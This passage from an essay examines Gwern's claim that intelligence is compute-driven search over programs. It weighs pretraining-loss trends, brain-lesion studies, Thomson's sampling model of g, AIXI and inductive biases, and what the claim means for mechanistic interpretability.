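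In claim 4, Gwern says that more intelligence is more compute for the search. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presents a related view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He also published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, so readers can see how that process has gone.

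Pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would be expected to slow, because each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

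More compute alone could explain this speed-up only if compute had been growing slowly before. Over a short stretch of the curve, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount, so a sevenfold speed-up takes about seven times as many doublings a year. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow by 4^7, or about 16,000-fold, a year. That isn't feasible, so better methods or better data would have to explain most of the change. But if compute had been growing by only 30% a year, it would now have to grow by 1.3^7, or about sixfold, a year, which a rich company can afford.

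The slower growth is quite plausible. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which he doubts but can't rule out because the test sample was small. Without knowing the compute behind each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Even gw's account, the most favourable to compute, includes two years of improved methods.

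A cleaner test holds compute fixed. Patel, who interviewed Gwern, ran such a test with Han in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They paired the best-known public training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained small models on every kind of combination. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a model trained with 2025 recipes and data could match one from 2019 with about 1/44 of the compute.

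If compute alone made one learner smarter than another, that factor would be 1. The result is a problem for the unqualified form of claim 4, especially because the larger gain came from data, which the claim leaves out. However, the result comes from small models on fairly easy tests, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large ones. They also think research on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all, for example by stopping long training runs from breaking down. Gwern had written much the same in 2022, when he attributed the progress of deep learning almost entirely to hardware and better use of it.

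*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers a longer period, with more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement.

Such a division may not mean much, though. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, the same method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Most of that gain appears only when someone has both the method and the compute, so there is no right way to credit it to one or the other.

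Loss is also an incomplete measure of intelligence. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer. Gwern could count both as search, because reinforcement learning tries things and keeps what works, and a model that reasons for longer is literally searching "for longer".

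But models may differ in how much they gain from the extra time. OpenAI's loss recently plunged, while two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, showed no corresponding jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because some models make better use of additional output than others. If they are right, two models could spend the same compute on a problem and one would get further because it searches better, which is a difference in intelligence that claim 4 does not allow for.

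## Weighing the objections of Patel and later readers

Few people seem to have argued with Gwern's theory in public. Patel pushed back during the interview. Daniel Tan, an interpretability researcher, later discussed the theory with a handful of readers under his LessWrong post of 30 December 2024. The post was about his change of research direction, and Gwern came up only in a comment containing material left over from the draft.

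The episode as a whole got far more attention. Branwen writes that people who mentioned the video to him were uniformly positive, but that most comments were extremely negative when clips circulated again on Twitter in mid-2026. He doesn't say which clips, so we can't tell from either reaction what anyone thought of this passage.

### General horsepower

Patel's smart friends seem to him to have "more juice" in general, rather than a long tail of learned programs. If intelligence were a collection of separate programs, one might expect people to be good at what they had practised and ordinary at everything else.

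In claim 4, Gwern replies by accepting Patel's point about horsepower. Someone with more compute would find better programs in every subject, so Patel's friends would look the same if Gwern were right. Patel and Gwern disagree about what the brain does with its compute, which nobody can settle by watching clever people.

The reply commits Gwern to the testable claim that smarter people's brains do more computing. Nobody can measure that directly, but brain size is a crude stand-in. Gideon Nave and colleagues reported in 2019 that brain volume and fluid intelligence correlated at about 0.2 in more than 13,000 British adults, which means volume accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Brain size doesn't reflect how fast neurons work or how well they are connected, and the test was short, so the true link with compute could be much stronger. Still, other causes could explain much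 of the variation.

Gwern also argues against a master algorithm on the grounds that nobody ever finds an "IQ gland". But such an algorithm needn't sit in one place. If every patch of the neocortex ran the same learning procedure, damage to one spot wouldn't eliminate it.

### What brain damage does to intelligence

Taken literally, Gwern's claim is only that damage to one spot could not eliminate fluid intelligence. On a stronger reading, fluid intelligence comes from countless small programs all over the brain, so its loss should depend on the amount of damage and not the location. Researchers have tested this in people with strokes, tumours and other localised injuries.

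Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) compared the locations of 241 patients' brain injuries with their scores on a measure of general intelligence, which is broader than fluid intelligence because it also reflects learned knowledge. Low scores were associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, mostly on the left, and to the fibres connecting its parts. In the same year, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied fluid intelligence in 80 patients. Only damage to the frontal and parietal regions that are active in brain scans during many kinds of difficult task predicted a loss of fluid intelligence.

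Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues (2023) compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test where people pick the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Only patients with frontal damage scored worse than the healthy group, especially those with damage on the right. Damage to the network that Woolgar's team had singled out did not affect scores.

The three teams disagree about which parts of the brain matter most, including which side matters more. But all of them found that location matters, which is a problem for the strong reading. The literal reading is still consistent with their results, since none of them found a spot whose loss abolishes fluid intelligence.

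Gwern could answer that the frontal lobes recombine learned programs located elsewhere. That would fit the data, though recombining still sounds like a job for a master algorithm. Alternatively, the frontal lobes might do something simpler, like holding intermediate results while other regions work on them. Damage to a computer's memory slows every program, even though the memory is not a master algorithm.

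### Correlated scores without a general faculty

An older defence of special cases, which Gwern didn't use, comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and inferred a general factor, g. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that many small abilities could produce the same pattern.

Suppose the mind has a huge number of independent small abilities, all equally variable. Test i uses a random fraction p_i of them, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities used. Two tests then correlate because they happen to share some abilities. On average, the correlation is

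$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i}\sqrt{p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\times\sqrt{p_j}$$

If one test uses 64% of the abilities and another uses 25%, they correlate at √0.64 × √0.25 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a single general factor, each correlation is also the product of one number per test, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which account is right.

Thomson's model explains Patel's impression without any general quantity. Gwern's claim 4 doesn't rule one out, because if people differ only in compute, then compute is the general factor.

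The psychologist Arthur Jensen objected to the model because some tests that seem to have little in common correlate strongly, while some very similar ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate less than one would expect. The model's defenders can reply that surface similarity is a poor guide to which abilities a test uses.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a theory related to Thomson's in 2016. In it, most tests draw on the same few processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and these depend heavily on frontal and parietal regions. This fits the lesion studies better than evenly scattered abilities do. It also means that some of Gwern's special cases would be much more general than others.

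### Evolution, and Gwern's own doubts

Patel also asked why something as simple and valuable as search took so long to evolve. Gwern answers (claim 6) that genes can supply small programs with fewer resources than search. The programs have to be small because the human genome, with about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, too many for genes to list one by one, so an animal that needs long programs has to learn much of their content. An animal in a stable niche mostly doesn't need long programs.

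Some learning is ancient and widespread. Bees learn which flowers are worth visiting, and even a roundworm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid harmful bacteria. Under claim 4, these animals have the same kind of intelligence as humans, only less of it. The remaining question is why so few species evolved so much compute. Gwern's explanation that compute takes a lot of energy seems right, since the human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. But a brain that ran a master algorithm would use just as much energy, so this explanation answers the objection but isn't evidence for Gwern's theory.

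Gwern doubts whether one theory covers both brains and networks. He wonders why GPT-4 memorised so much without being creative, while humans remember so little and still seem smart. One day he argues that language models need less data than humans to learn the same thing, and the next day he argues the opposite. At the end of the published Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, he lists questions he hopes to see answered by 2050, including why our brains are so oversized compared to artificial neural networks. That question is awkward for claim 4 because if a brain has far more compute than a network but isn't correspondingly smarter, it must be using its compute less well, and how well a mind uses its compute is a second ingredient.

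### Is the claim too general to be useful?

Tan originally listed AIXI among the more "principled" alternatives to Gwern's proposal. Readers objected that AIXI is search over Turing machines with unlimited compute, and one was "pretty sure" that Gwern had it in mind. Tan agreed and edited his comment to equate the two.

The same reader argued that nothing more principled than AIXI is possible without saying something about the actual world. On this view, a very specific program generates our universe, with its three dimensions of space, one of time and particular particle fields. Intelligence is how closely a mind approximates the best problem-solving algorithm for that environment. Tan accepted this too, and thought it strengthened his own point. He called Gwern's formula "so general as to yield very little insight", and warned that anything added to make it more specific might be wrong.

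Another commenter went further and described learning, at its most general, as building ever larger look-up tables, with the "no free lunch" theorems in mind. These theorems show that no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs has a full table of 1,048,576 entries. If every possible table is equally likely, a learner that has seen a million entries can still only guess the remaining 48,576.

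A look-up table is also a program. If storing one counts as a successful search, then Gwern's description covers pure memorisation as well as understanding, and it's hard to think of a learner it would exclude.

The idea that deep learning is a search for programs met the same complaint in 2026. A critic with a doctorate from a program-synthesis lab, where researchers build software that writes programs, saw little in it beyond the observation that programs are fancy curves. A defender replied that the critic had mixed up two claims. The first, which is trivially true, is that programs are functions, so anyone fitting a function is in some sense looking for a program. The second, which is much bolder, is that deep learning behaves like Solomonoff induction because it can find almost any efficient program and favours simple ones.

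Fitting points from a few cycles of a sine wave shows the difference. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through all of them, but it will head towards infinity just past the last point. A learner that could search a wide range of programs and preferred short ones would find the sine function and continue the wave. Both learners find a function, but only the second does what the bold claim describes.

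The critic then asked what else networks could be doing, and was surprised that many people didn't already see things this way. The defender pointed out that professors were still calling language models "stochastic parrots". So the bold claim isn't trivial, even if some experts find it obvious. It also affects what to expect from AI. If training approximates an ideal learner, there is no reason in principle to expect a hard ceiling on scaling, though data or money could still run out.

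This rescues part of Gwern's theory. He presents it as a lesson from the success of scaling, so he presumably means more than that programs are functions, and his 2020 essay included the preference for simple solutions that he left out of the interview. But the bold claim is about neural networks, so extending it to brains requires a further argument. It also doesn't support "no master algorithm", as the example of the 100 tasks showed.

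### Does anything actually search this way?

The commenter who brought up look-up tables didn't think Gwern's claim could be literally true, because AIXI is such an unrealistic model of future AI. Even AIXItl, Hutter's limited version, is impractical. It considers programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, and needs roughly t × 2^l steps to choose each action, which is about 10^30 × t steps when l is just 100.

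This rules out reading Gwern as describing an enumeration, but he called his claim the "10,000 foot view", and a search can be looser than an enumeration. The program-synthesis critic pictures a network starting with a vast number of overlapping solutions, many of which training can strengthen or weaken at once. For a while, the small network that learned modular addition held both a memorised table and a trigonometric method. If large networks also hold several solutions at once, "search over programs" describes training better than it first seemed to.

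The same commenter accepted a related claim, that inductive biases mattered much less than researchers in the 2000s and early 2010s believed. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learner that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small detectors all over a picture, which builds in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

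Another reader pointed out that some bias is unavoidable, because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points. Even AIXI prefers short programs. Tan replied that he objected only to narrow biases, such as designing a network around a particular kind of data, which he thought had roughly zero net benefit compared with biases learned from the data. He gave two examples, but then noticed that both supported the other side. A convolutional network with random, untrained weights can extract features good enough for recognising handwritten digits, and a random transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) can do modular addition after learning only how to represent its inputs. If a network works well when most of its weights are random, much of its performance must come from its design.

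His better example was MLP-Mixer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them with very simple layers. It can match convolutional networks, which have many more assumptions about images built in. But it does best with a very large training set, and its structure is also designed. So a built-in assumption can reduce the data a learner needs, and a learner with more data can partly do without it. This doesn't show that the assumptions never mattered.

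In the interview, Gwern said he came to a similar view after noticing that very different designs for generating images all worked well given enough GPUs. Before that, he had thought that algorithms required deep insight. He also mentioned ResNets, networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. By his account, someone published the idea in 1988 and it worked, but at such a small scale that people forgot it until 2015. He concluded that compute comes first, because researchers can't do trial and error without it.

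On this view, people find even good algorithms by searching with a lot of compute. But the example also shows why compute isn't enough. In 2015, ordinary networks got worse when researchers made them very deep, and adding the shortcuts fixed the problem. Training deeper networks without shortcuts would have wasted most of the extra compute.

### Understanding a heap of special cases

Tan raised Gwern's claim because of what it might mean for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. He asked why anyone should expect to understand a network if it is only a collection of special cases. He thought researchers should in that case concentrate on testing what models do and demonstrating dangerous behaviour.

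Tan already had other reasons for giving up on the field. His post describes six months of work with little to show for it, including a mostly fruitless search for the mechanism that makes a small language model refuse requests. He was more impressed by studies of behaviour, such as the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces a related shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe, using test tasks to measure progress. Becoming less ambitious about reverse-engineering evidently doesn't require a view on Turing machines.

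The commenter who had called AIXI unrealistic answered with the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed mainly by the researcher John Wentworth. This is the idea that the world itself has good high-level summaries, and that many different minds will learn the same ones. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but predicting how hard it pushes on the walls requires only a few quantities, such as temperature and volume. Real minds lack the compute to simulate every molecule, so they have to use summaries like these. If the summaries are also fairly distinct from one another, and other minds converge on them, people might recognise many of their own concepts inside a network.

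This argument depends on limited compute, which is also central to Gwern's theory. A searcher that can't run long calculations benefits from reusing a summary across many problems. So even if Gwern is right about search, the programs it finds may share concepts that people can recognise. The commenter still expected that a mechanistic understanding of AI would probably not arrive in time, if at all, and preferred to make models safer by changing their training data.

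People could also understand a heap of special cases one piece at a time. The memorised table that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for last digits is highly specialised, and researchers have read it. If a network contained a million such pieces and each took a person an hour to read, reading them all would take about 500 working years, which is a reason to automate the work.

Tan saw a harder problem than the numbers, which is that when researchers find a rule that matches what part of a network does, a slightly more general rule can always match it too, and the two will give different predictions in new situations. Claude's last-digit features show that this difficulty is real. They also respond to text that contains no sums, so anyone who had tested them only on written sums would have described them too narrowly.
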